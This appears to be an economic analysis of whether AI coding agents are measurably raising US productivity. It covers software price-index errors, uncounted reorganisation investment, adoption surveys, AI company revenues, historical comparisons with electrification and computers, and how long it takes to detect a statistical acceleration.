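Software is about 2% of GDP, so if its price index rises 10 percentage points a year too fast, official statistics understate annual GDP growth by about 0.2 points. The error would have to be about 50 points every year to understate growth by a full point.

### The jump in consumer software prices

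An error of that size did occur briefly, but only in the measurement of prices that households pay. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, a Federal Reserve Board note by Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), examines the official price index for this category, which had fallen by about 5% a year for 25 years. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the index rose by about 20%, an annual rate of 73%.

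Part of the rise came from flash drives rather than software. BEA took the index from the consumer price survey, where the category includes flash drives and blank discs, although BEA's own category excludes both. The price of popular flash drives had risen by 69% since November, as data centres bought up memory chips.

The index also did not explicitly adjust for quality. If a company adds an AI assistant to its spreadsheet program and raises the subscription from $10 to $13, the index records a 30% price rise, however useful the assistant is. If the company charges more because customers run more AI queries, the index also counts that heavier use as a price rise. Carollo and colleagues suggest that added AI features may explain some of the increase.

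To see how much quality might matter, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran compared the standard test results of AI models released around the start and end of the period, and found an average improvement of 39%. They then assumed that only part of this improvement made consumer software better.

| Assumption | Annualised price rise |
|---|---|
| Published index | 73% |
| Without flash drives and blank discs | 52% |
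| Also counting a quarter of the AI improvement as better software | 22% |
| Counting half of it | 1% |

The last two rows are illustrations, because nobody knows how much a model's ability to solve more mathematics problems improves a household's photo editor. Barbarino and colleagues regard the full 39% as a likely upper limit.

If software prices rose because programs got better, the price index made recorded output too low, but the effect on GDP over a full year was small. *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (Hoenig, 2026), a commentary from the brokerage Schwab, reports that software prices rose by a record 17% in the year to June 2026. The Richmond Fed calculated that the category, which makes up a little over 1% of consumer spending, added more than 0.15 percentage points to yearly inflation at its peak. If all of that reflected better quality, real consumer spending grew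 about 0.15 points faster than recorded, and GDP about 0.1 points faster. If true prices kept falling by 5% a year, recorded GDP growth was about 0.14 points too low.

BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced a change to the index. Starting with the figures of 30 September, a composite adds producer prices for games and for web hosting to the consumer survey. This should better match what households buy, but it does not directly measure the value of new AI features.

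The price index for business software moved the other way, falling at an annual rate of 11.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment*, in figures from before the September update. That raised recorded investment while the consumer index was lowering recorded consumption. The business index is also erratic, falling at an annual rate of 12.0% in the second quarter of 2025 and rising at 7.1% in the third. Because business software is 2% of GDP, a swing of that size changes annualised growth by about 0.4 percentage points even if firms spend the same amount.

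### Training and reorganisation

Firms also make investments that the accounts do not count at all. To use agents well, a company may have to train its staff, rewrite its review rules and reorganise its teams. The accounts treat this work as an ordinary running cost, although the firm does it for the sake of later output. In a 2021 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed that such investment makes measured productivity growth too low at first and too high later. They called the pattern the productivity J-curve. Roughly:

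measured growth ≈ true growth − yearly change in (uncounted investment ÷ output)

Staff at a hypothetical firm work 20,000 hours a year and produce $120 of value an hour. For two years they spend a tenth of their time reorganising, which afterwards lets them produce 8% more.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on reorganisation | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Measured output per hour | $120 | $108 | $108 | $129.60 |
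| Output per hour, counting reorganisation at cost | $120 | $120 | $120 | $129.60 |
| Measured growth | – | −10% | 0% | 20% |
| True growth | – | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Measured growth is too low only in year 1, when the uncounted work increases. In year 2, the measured level is still too low, but growth is correct. The 20% jump in year 3 combines a real gain of 8% with the staff's return to ordinary work. TFP is also misleading, because the 8% gain is the return on two years of investment that is missing from the accounts.

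Evidence from earlier technology gives the idea some support. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software would have put US TFP 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. But they inferred the size of that investment from firms' stock market values, which also reflect monopoly power and optimism.

Some of the evidence on AI fits a J-curve. Financial executives perceived larger gains in 2025 than their revenue showed, firms spend much of their AI budgets on services and training, and adjusted TFP fell in the year to mid-2026 while AI use was rising. But ineffective tools that take up time would produce the same early figures, and only a later rise in productivity would distinguish the two explanations.

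The hidden investment would also have to be large, reaching 2.1% of output to hide 0.7 points of growth a year for three years. That is equivalent to about 42 hours of work a year for every full-time worker. But 44% of US employees report no encouragement, tools or training from their employer, and if the others did all the work, they would have to put in about 75 hours each. The median firm in the executives' survey planned to spend about $300 per employee on AI in 2026, or roughly 0.2% of the average US worker's output. Staff time is extra, but it would have to cost about nine times as much as that budget for the total to reach 2.1%.

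A J-curve for AI also cannot explain why measured growth rose in 2023. The investment phase should have lowered it.

### Programs without a price

Coding agents let non-programmers make software they would once have bought. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. Of the respondents, 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents.

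Recorded output can fall when employees build software that their employer used to buy. If an accountant spends a week building a replacement for a $50,000 licence, the software company loses a sale and recorded investment falls by $50,000. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's estimate of software that organisations produce for their own use does not include the replacement, because it counts only the pay of programmers and systems analysts. If the software company's staff then make something else of equal value, recorded output returns to its old level but still excludes the accountant's program.

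Nobody has measured how much spending such programs have displaced. If the 32% had each cut their software spending by 5%, the total reduction would be 1.6% of software spending, or about 0.03% of GDP. Malo and colleagues point out that a replacement saves money only if it is still cheaper after the customer pays for checking, hosting, maintenance and failures. One set of 12 programs they examined took 12 days of public development, but these were early versions of unproven reliability.

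Their market data show no broad move away from buying software. Purchased software's share of US software investment has risen since 2023. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the share comes from BEA's accounts, which can miss software that firms build for themselves. When agents let the same programmers write more software for their employer, measured own-account investment stays the same, and when an accountant writes software, the accounts don't count it. Purchased software's share could therefore rise in the figures even while firms were building more of their own.

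GDP also leaves out free programs and those that people make at home. If 50 million Americans each made or downloaded new software worth $500 a year to them, the total would be $25 billion, or about 0.08% of GDP. That may be too high, since the new apps of 2025 and 2026 attracted little additional use. Labour productivity has never covered what people produce for themselves in their spare time, such as meals or repairs, so leaving out home-made programs is not strictly an error in that measure. The omission matters more for judging whether agents make people better off.

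### Revisions

Statisticians correct some errors as better data arrive. On 25 November 2026, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised annualised GDP growth for the third quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, mainly because investment and consumer spending had been higher than first estimated. The first estimate of productivity growth for that quarter, 3.6%, had come out three weeks earlier. If hours are not revised and the GDP revision falls mostly on business output, productivity growth would rise to about 4.5% to 4.8% for the quarter, and from 2.1% to between 2.3% and 2.4% over the year.

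BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) made a similar revision to the quarter before, raising estimated GDP growth by 0.7 points, to 2.2%. The cut to the 2025 jobs total also raised measured output per worker by about 0.25%. Each of these revisions changed the measured level of productivity by roughly as much as theoretical estimates of what agents add in a year.

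The September update used tax records for 2023 but had none for 2024, so the output figures for the period when agents spread still depend on less complete sources. More revisions will follow, and they could raise or lower these figures.

BEA can also check GDP by adding up incomes instead of spending. In the third quarter of 2026, real income grew at an annual rate of 4.4%, almost as fast as GDP. If firms were selling far more than the spending data recorded, the extra money should appear as wages or profits, and the two measures would probably differ more. The check does not reveal errors in prices, or software that brings in no income.

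### Could these errors hide a large gain?

The table adds up the errors under generous assumptions. It omits revisions, which can go in both directions.

| Source of error | Assumption | Growth missed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Own-account software | Firms get twice as much for the same cost after three years | 0.11 points |
| Software for sale | The price index rises 10 points a year too fast | 0.20 points |
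| Training and reorganisation | Uncounted work reaches 1% of output after three years | 0.33 points |
| Free and home-made programs | Worth 0.08% of GDP after three years | 0.03 points |
| Total | | 0.67 points |

The errors would have to be three times this large to completely hide a gain of two points a year from agents. They could more easily hide a modest gain. Errors half this size would total about 0.33 points a year, slightly more than the 0.3 points that Hulten's rule gives for a 30% saving on software work.

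Economists tested a similar claim about the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004, that GDP had missed gains from smartphones and free internet services. In a 2017 paper, Syverson estimated that the slowdown had reduced output by at least $2.7 trillion a year by 2015. The largest available estimate of what people gained from the new services was less than a third of that. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that used or produced more information technology.

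David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found in 2016 that correcting the price indexes made the productivity slowdown after 2004 slightly worse. Official figures had understated the improvement in computers for decades, but the error reduced measured growth more before 2004, when the United States made more of its own computer equipment. Similarly, errors in today's figures can hide a rise in productivity growth only if they have become larger. The price index for packaged software was already almost flat in 2023, before supervised agents existed, so much of the 0.20 points in the table may have been missing from earlier growth figures too.

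## Why a large economy changes slowly

Americans produce roughly $32 trillion of goods and services a year, and employers pay out about half of that in wages and benefits. To raise output per hour by 1% without anyone working longer, the country has to produce another $320 billion a year, or about $2,000 per worker. (The official measure covers only the business sector, where about $240 billion would be enough.)

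### Spending on agents beside the whole economy

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) put Claude Code's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at more than $2.5 billion. The research firm Sacra, in *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge*, estimated $2 billion for Cursor and $1 billion for OpenAI's Codex at about the same time. Adding these figures counts some revenue twice, because Cursor pays Anthropic and other developers for their models.

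The AI companies' total sales are much larger, but they include chatbots and customers outside the United States. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's almost tripled over the same period, to $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

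| | Per year | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, early 2026 | $5.5 billion | 0.02% |
| All OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $108 billion | 0.34% |
| Extra output needed for a 1% rise in productivity | $320 billion | 1% |
| Wages and benefits of all US employees | $16 trillion | 50% |

Each dollar spent on agents would have to yield $58 of extra output for $5.5 billion of spending to raise national output by 1%. Spending has since grown a great deal. Anthropic's run rate was $14 billion in February, according to company statements listed in Willison (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that it reached $80 billion by the end of October. If the three coding products grew in proportion, they now bring in about $31 billion, and each dollar would need to yield about $10 of extra output.

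A yield of $4 per dollar spent is easier to defend. The company that ordered a doubling of output was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code in April 2026. At $200,000 a year, a developer costs about $16,700 a month. Demirer and colleagues estimated that supervised agents raised releases by 20%, and a gain of that size would be worth about $3,300 a month, or nearly four times the spending. This figure is still rough, because it leaves out the cost of extra review and assumes that customers value the new releases as much as the old ones.

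The next table starts from $5.5 billion and assumes that spending triples every year, all of it is American, and each dollar keeps yielding $4.

| | Spending on coding agents | Extra output, compared with GDP | Added to growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | $5.5 billion | 0.07% | 0.05 points |
| Early 2027 | $16.5 billion | 0.21% | 0.14 points |
| Early 2028 | $50 billion | 0.62% | 0.41 points |
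| Early 2029 | $149 billion | 1.86% | 1.24 points |

The agents' sales triple every year, but for the first two years their effect on national growth is far too small to see in quarterly data. In the fourth year, the effect would be easy to see. If spending has already reached $31 billion, the economy is about nine months ahead of this path.

Programming alone probably can't sustain this path to 2029. The United States has about 6 million coders. If they all used as much Claude Code as developers at that company did in April, it would cost about $61 billion a year. At $4 of extra output per dollar spent, the extra output would be just under 0.8% of GDP. Going beyond that would require each coder to use much more, or people who don't program to start using agents. The yield per dollar would also tend to fall, since firms usually begin with the most profitable uses.

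Revenue growth has already slowed. Anthropic's sales rose by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, Nolan reports, and OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion for the two months to the end of November (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Price cuts and discounts explain a little of the slowdown. They took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter growth, so at constant prices its sales would have risen by about 52%.

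### How many firms use AI, and how much

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% had by late 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, which raised the share immediately.

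On the wider question, the share of US employers using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to the series a consultancy tabulates for Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, half would be using AI by early 2030. The question's wording changed again in October, when the Bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, but the share barely moved.

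Large firms are well ahead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to early October.

| Employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

Industries differ about as much. In early May, the share was 39.7% in information and 33.9% in finance and insurance, compared with 19.8% nationally, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

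Other sources give much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in an index from Ramp, which tracks corporate spending, were paying for AI in September 2026. But the index covers only Ramp's customers, and it counts a firm that buys one subscription the same as one that runs agents all night.

National productivity depends on how much firms use AI as well as how many use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses a more detailed survey of firms from November 2025 to January 2026. It found that 18% of firms used AI, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Of the users, 57% had it in three or fewer business functions, so about 8% of all firms used it in four or more. About 7% used AI in their IT departments, where most coding agents would be. These firms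 are a closer match for heavy users of coding agents, but a department counts even if one person in it occasionally asks a chatbot for help.

Use by individuals is also light. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and Bick and colleagues found that fewer than half of workers had adopted generative AI in most of the occupations and tasks they studied. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all in mid-2026, according to Carollo and colleagues. Even if all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue came from Americans, it would be about $675 per US worker per year, less than the software company spends on one developer in a month.

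The intensity of AI use has more room to grow than adoption does. Firms that employ about a third of workers already use AI, so universal adoption could only triple the number of people at such firms. AI spending per worker at those firms could rise tenfold or more before it matched what a software company spends on AI per developer.

### What slows a firm down

A firm can install a coding agent in an afternoon, but it may need years to change how it works.

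*The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026) uses a bank loan as an example. Several lenders use AI to read documents at the start of an application and to check the file at the end. This saves time and money, but the application still passes through the same steps in between. A new process would need new rules about who decides and on what evidence.

Such changes cost money before they bring any in. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) distinguishes the price of running a model, which is easy to observe, from the fixed cost of connecting it to a firm's own systems, which is often high and hard to measure. In a speech that appears in World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr pointed to the further costs of retraining workers, developing good management practice and running experiments that may fail.

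A fixed cost would help explain why AI use differs by firm size. If connecting an agent safely costs $200,000, a company with 1,000 programmers pays $200 per programmer, while a company with five pays $40,000 per programmer. But the smallest firms use AI slightly more than those with five to nine employees, perhaps because they have few systems to connect.

Changes to old computer systems are harder to check. An insurer's claims program may be decades old, with incomplete documentation and few automated tests, so neither a programmer nor an agent can quickly check that a change hasn't broken something else. This may be one reason AI raised output much less in the software company's older projects than in its newer ones.

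A firm may refuse even a tool that works well because of security and liability risks. Suppose a hospital could save $150,000 a year by letting agents change its patient-records system without human approval. If this adds a 1% yearly chance of a failure costing $20 million, the expected loss is $200,000 a year, which is more than it would save, so the hospital should decline.

Evidence on how long such caution lasts comes mostly from older forms of AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Coding agents may spread faster because they produce ordinary code that people can inspect before running it.

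People have to review the agents' code, however, and companies have been slow to hire the young programmers who would become experienced reviewers. A firm can double its number of agents in a day, but a beginner needs years to learn to judge a risky change to a payment system. Automatic review can relieve this shortage only where firms trust it.

### What slows the spread from firm to firm

National productivity also rises when customers and workers move to more productive firms. If firms with a tenth of an industry's output become 20% more productive by using agents, the industry's productivity rises 2%. If those firms grew to half of the industry, the gain would be 10%. But at two percentage points of market share a year, that shift would take 20 years and add only 0.4 points to the industry's annual productivity growth.

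Customers have many reasons to stay with their current suppliers, including long contracts and the trouble of moving their data. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger and more productive firms are more likely to use AI, and young firms usually start small. Hiring is also weak. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), Fed governor Barr put job creation over the previous year near zero, so a growing firm had to hire mostly people who already had jobs.

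Competition can speed up the change if slower firms copy the leaders. Agents are easier to copy than a factory because a rival can buy the same ones, but it cannot buy the leader's reorganised teams or tests.

Much of the economy also involves little coding for agents to speed up. Soto and colleagues classify construction, utilities, transport, hotels and restaurants as industries with low exposure to AI. Better software can help a builder schedule deliveries, but people still have to lay the bricks. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed industries, but a similar gap had existed for years, so the difference is little evidence that AI has widened it.

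If industries that use a lot of software pass their savings on as lower prices, their share of spending may shrink, as it did for computing equipment. When productivity growth rises by one percentage point in industries that produce a third of output, it adds 0.33 points to national productivity growth. If their share falls to a quarter, the same rise adds 0.25 points.

### Computing capacity

AI coding agents run on chips, and in 2026 the companies that supply agents ran short of cheap ones. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That was more than a quarter of its operating expenses. Nolan reports that this capacity cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly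 on computing and infrastructure.

Demand had probably exceeded Anthropic's planned capacity, since a company with spare chips would not pay such prices. But AI companies were cutting prices for customers in the same months, which suggests that the shortage was reducing suppliers' profits more than it was limiting use.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms also cut the computing a model needs for the same work by two-thirds each year. If the two gains are separate, the amount of work of a given difficulty that agents could do rose about fourteenfold in a year. Harder tasks use up part of this gain, because an agent that works for hours needs far more computing than one that answers a question.

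For now, computing capacity therefore seems to slow the change less than reorganisation does. It could become a bigger constraint, since Epoch AI expects growth in capacity to slow and data centres take years to build. A shortage would reduce use more than productivity, because higher prices would first end the least valuable uses.

### Electricity in factories

Economists often compare these delays with the spread of electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners put machines where the shaft could reach them, often on several floors, and a fault in the shaft could stop every machine.

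Edison's engineers developed commercial electric lighting in 1879, but productivity gains from electricity became large only in the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Warren Devine's 1983 history describes the later change to unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, place machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others.

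Electricity overtook steam in American manufacturing only around 1920, and the transition lasted into the 1940s, according to Rinehart's (2026) testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee. Rinehart quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business." In his 1990 paper, David attributed much of the delay to old factories that still worked and were seldom profitable to replace early. New factory layouts spread fastest in growing industries that had to build anyway.

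### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Bove, 2026, *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*). Economists later called this the productivity paradox.

Part of the explanation was that computers were too small a share of capital to add much to national growth, even if they earned a very high return. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel calculated in 1994 that computers made up only about 2% of the equipment and buildings that US businesses owned.

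Output per hour then surged between 1995 and 2004. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) attribute this primarily to the country's role in the global information technology industry. Gains also came from firms that used computers. Daly describes retailers that kept less stock in their warehouses, and haulage firms that used satellite navigation to drive fewer miles with empty lorries. She also recalls businesses redesigning whole processes around software, though deregulation, globalisation and stable energy prices helped in the same period.

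Data published in 1995 and 1996 showed no sign of faster productivity growth, but later revisions showed that it had begun before 1995. Bove adds that labour productivity accelerated ahead of total factor productivity (TFP) from mid-1996, much as it has in the 2020s. The resemblance is weak evidence of a coming boom, since any burst of investment can raise labour productivity without raising TFP.

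### Where the comparison fails

A software team can start using a coding agent the day it decides to and cancel it a month later, without needing a new building. A factory owner in 1905 might have waited 20 years for an old plant to wear out before replacing it. Claude Code went from public release to $2.5 billion of yearly sales in about nine months.

Agents can also do some of the work of installing themselves, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Agents can write the code that links an old database to a new program, produce missing tests and translate an outdated system into a modern language. This should lower the fixed cost that Soto and colleagues describe, most of all for small firms that could not afford the specialists. It helps much less with liability or long contracts, and managers still have to agree on who is responsible for what.

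The comparison also depends on the starting date chosen for AI. Daly traces its origins to the 1940s and 1950s, which would make AI about as old as electric power was when it transformed factories. AI is four years old if counted from ChatGPT's release, and less than two if counted from the arrival of supervised coding agents. The historical comparison can therefore support a forecast of a boom next year or in the 2050s.

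### Decades or a few years

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations changing their habits. In their view, faster progress in methods does little to speed up this last process. They also warn that figures on how many people have tried AI don't show how little most of them use it.

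Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects a much faster change, though not an instant one. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that physical experiments, laws and habits would limit even very capable AI at first, but that AI would increasingly find ways around them. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he acknowledged that large companies were adopting Claude Code more slowly than individual programmers and start-ups, partly because of legal and security checks. He still expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology. Anthropic's value depends on that forecast being right, but its sales are also some of the best evidence for it.

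The two positions seem so far apart partly because they rest on different measures. At its recent growth rate, the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI would not reach a quarter until about 2032. Yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rose more than fivefold over the past year. Both figures can be right, because an agent that works alone for three hours adds to its supplier's revenue but adds very little to the time a person spends using AI. As more agents work this way, hours of use will become a worse measure of how intensively people use AI.

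Amodei's timetable is most plausible for software, where firms can install agents quickly and test much of what they produce. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger in hospitals, banks and construction, where mistakes are more serious or the work is physical. Most American working hours are outside software. If every coder in the country used agents heavily, national output would rise by less than 1%, on the estimate above. A much larger gain within a few years would require other industries to change quickly too.

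## What would count as a lasting acceleration

Even if other industries adopted agents quickly, the faster growth could end in a few years. An acceleration lasts only if output per hour keeps growing faster after most firms have adopted the tools.

### Possible paths for output per hour

No official threshold defines an acceleration. The table compares four possible paths against a baseline in which productivity keeps growing 1.5% a year, the US business average between 2005 and 2022.

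| Path | Growth in the first three years | Growth after that | Output per hour after ten years, compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain of 1% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1% higher |
| Pace since 2023 continues | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% higher |
| Return to the growth of 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 19% higher |
| Faster than any decade since the Second World War | 4% | 4% | 28% higher |

A one-time productivity gain can look like a lasting acceleration while firms are still adopting agents. If they adopt slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, a 1% gain might add 0.2 points to productivity growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Growth would go from 1.5% to 1.7%, 2.1% and 1.7%, then back to 1.5%. The second year would match the 2.1% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports for the year to the third quarter of 2026, but growth over ten years would average only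 1.6%.

The size of an acceleration also depends on the baseline. Gordon and Sayed (2024) put productivity growth in private business at 1.1% a year in the 2010s, the slowest decade on record, compared with 2.4% between 1950 and 2009. They calculate that growth in the 2010s would have been 1.9% without the effects of the recession and the rehiring that followed it. The average of 2.2% since the end of 2019 is twice the actual rate for the 2010s, but only 0.3 percentage points above the adjusted rate.

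### How long a rise takes to detect

Quarterly growth varies so much that its average takes years to settle. The standard error of the average, a measure of how far it is likely to be from the true rate, equals the standard deviation of quarterly growth divided by the square root of the number of quarters. A common rule is to treat a rise as real once it reaches two standard errors. This gives:

quarters needed = (2 × standard deviation ÷ rise in growth)²

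If annualised quarterly productivity growth has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a one-point rise in average growth takes (2 × 2.5 ÷ 1)² = 25 quarters, or just over six years, to reach two standard errors. A half-point rise takes 100 quarters, or 25 years. By Hulten's rule, a 30% saving on software work would add 0.3 points a year, which would take 278 quarters, or almost 70 years, to detect at that threshold. A return to the growth of 1996–2004 would take eight years to detect.

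Recent data suggest a somewhat smaller standard deviation. Two editions of FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025, 2026) cover spring 2024 to mid-2026. With the latest quarter's 3.6% added, growth ranged from −1.8% to 5.2%, and its standard deviation was about 2.0 points. In FRED's data for a calmer period, the start of 2016 to early 2017, growth ranged from 0.3% to 2.7%, and the standard deviation was only 0.9 points. Neither period includes a recession, when productivity growth varies much more, so 2.5 points is a reasonable assumption for a longer period.

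| Standard deviation | Quarters to detect one point | Quarters to detect half a point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 points (2016 to early 2017) | 4 | 13 |
| 2.0 points (2024–2026) | 16 | 64 |
| 2.5 points (assumed) | 25 | 100 |

In some ways, the formula understates how long it takes to detect a rise. After 25 quarters, a true one-point rise has only a 50% chance of passing the test, because random variation pushes the measured rise below one point half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 50 quarters.

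The formula also assumes the old growth rate is known exactly. If economists estimate it using the 72 quarters from 2005 through 2022, detecting a one-point rise takes 39 new quarters instead of 25. They could never detect a half-point rise this way, because two standard errors of the old average alone come to 0.6 points.

Another simplification is treating each quarter's growth as independent of the last. The average settles sooner if weak quarters tend to follow strong ones, and later if good or bad spells persist. Growth over four quarters looks much steadier, ranging only from 2.1% to 2.9% between mid-2025 and mid-2026 in the FRED data. But consecutive figures share three of their four quarters, so five similar figures in a row are much weaker evidence than they seem.

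Revisions add to the uncertainty. According to Quartz (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth in early 2026 at 0.8%, then cut the estimate to 0.3% in June. By August it was 0.8% again. The estimate for 2024 was 2.7% in March 2025, but CME Group gives a later figure of 3.0%.

### The odds of a high-growth regime

Economists can also estimate the odds that growth has already moved to a higher average. Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster did this in a San Francisco Fed letter in May 2026, using a regime-switching model. A productivity regime is a period of years over which average growth stays high or stays low. In outline, the method works as follows:

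1. The model assumes that the economy is always in a high-growth or a low-growth regime, and that quarterly growth varies around that regime's average.
2. Past data provide estimates of the two averages, the size of the quarterly variation and the chance of switching from one regime to the other.
3. For each new quarter, the model starts with the previous probability of high growth and adjusts it for the chance of a switch.
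4. It compares how likely the new growth figure would be in each regime, and raises or lowers the probability accordingly.
5. After the last quarter, it works backwards and recalculates the earlier probabilities using everything that happened later.

Suppose growth averages 3% in the high regime and 1.5% in the low one, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points in each and a 2% chance of switching each quarter. If the probability of being in the high regime was 30% last quarter, the chance of a switch raises it to 31% before this quarter's growth is known. Growth of 3.6% is about 1.4 times as likely in the high regime as in the low one, so it would raise the probability to 38%. If growth then fell to 0.8% the next quarter, the probability would return to 31%.

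With data to the end of 2025, Abdelrahman and Foerster found a 57% chance of a high-growth regime using labour productivity, but only 21% using utilisation-adjusted total factor productivity (TFP). Both can be right, because more capital per worker raises labour productivity but not TFP. Neither result shows whether AI is the cause.

These odds predate the first half of 2026, when adjusted TFP fell. That fall would probably lower the 21%. The odds can also change quickly. As recently as May 2024, Foerster wrote in a post that Daly cites that a new period of high growth remained unlikely.

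Abdelrahman and Foerster then ran the model on data only up to 1997 to see what it would have shown early in the computer boom. Both probabilities were rising in 1996 and 1997, and labour productivity gave the more optimistic signal, but neither made a boom certain. With data to 2025, the model identifies the same boom much more clearly because the data include the strong growth that followed. Even the 1997 test was easier than detecting a boom as it happens, because it used revised figures that weren't available at the time.

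A result like today's is therefore compatible with the early stages of a boom. But Abdelrahman and Foerster chose 1997 knowing that a boom followed. To judge how much the resemblance matters, we would also need to know how often the model gave similar odds and growth then faded.

### Judging the 1990s boom as it happened

In the mid-1990s, Federal Reserve officials had to set interest rates without knowing that a productivity boom had begun. Unemployment was falling, they were worried about inflation, and official data showed little improvement in productivity. Standard models implied that they should raise rates.

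Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, distrusted the productivity figures because they did not fit the surge in spending on computers. According to Daly, Greenspan looked at detailed industry data, talked to executives, and concluded that the economy could grow faster without raising inflation. His colleagues agreed to wait, and growth stayed strong.

Greenspan's success shows that detailed evidence can reveal a boom before the national average does. But it is only one case, and an official who trusted executives' hopes for a boom that never came would be less well known. A mistake may also do more harm now, with inflation recently at 3.7%. Daly says the 1990s provide no playbook for AI and recommends looking for inconsistencies in the data and trying to resolve them. In her November speech, she said she was watching economic growth, productivity, inflation and the labour market together.

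The Fed is gathering similar evidence again. It has set up a task force on productivity and jobs, and the programme of the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) included business leaders as well as economists. However, the opening panel, on the pace of adoption, consisted of the heads of the technology companies Palo Alto Networks, Stripe and Affirm. The packaging and healthcare executives who spoke later may be better guides to the industries where most people work.

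A few quarters of productivity data don't settle much, and economists' judgements can change with a single revision. In March 2026, Imas updated his review of the evidence to say that the revised national figures showed signs of gains from AI, and reported that Furman now agreed with Brynjolfsson about this. But productivity grew at an annual rate of less than 1% in the first quarter, though this doesn't prove them wrong.

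### Testing whether AI is the cause

Even a clear acceleration could have another cause. The table lists results that would help to distinguish coding agents from the alternatives.

| Evidence | If agents were the main cause | Result that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| TFP and capital | Adjusted TFP or software capital grows faster | Nearly all the growth comes from buildings and equipment |
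| Industries | Gains spread to industries that use software | Gains stay with companies that sell AI or computing |
| Intensity of use | Heavy users speed up more than light users | Both groups speed up equally |
| Timing | Gains follow adoption | Gains come before adoption |
| Revisions and downturns | The faster growth survives both | New data or the next recovery erases it |
| Other countries | Growth rises roughly in line with use | Heavy-using countries see no rise, or light-using ones see the same rise |

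Weak TFP growth in the short run does not rule out a lasting acceleration, because firms may be spending time on reorganisation that raises productivity only later. But supporters of this J-curve argument could use it to explain away any bad result unless they say in advance how long the delay should last. If adjusted TFP were still flat several years after firms had stopped reorganising, delay would no longer be a good explanation.

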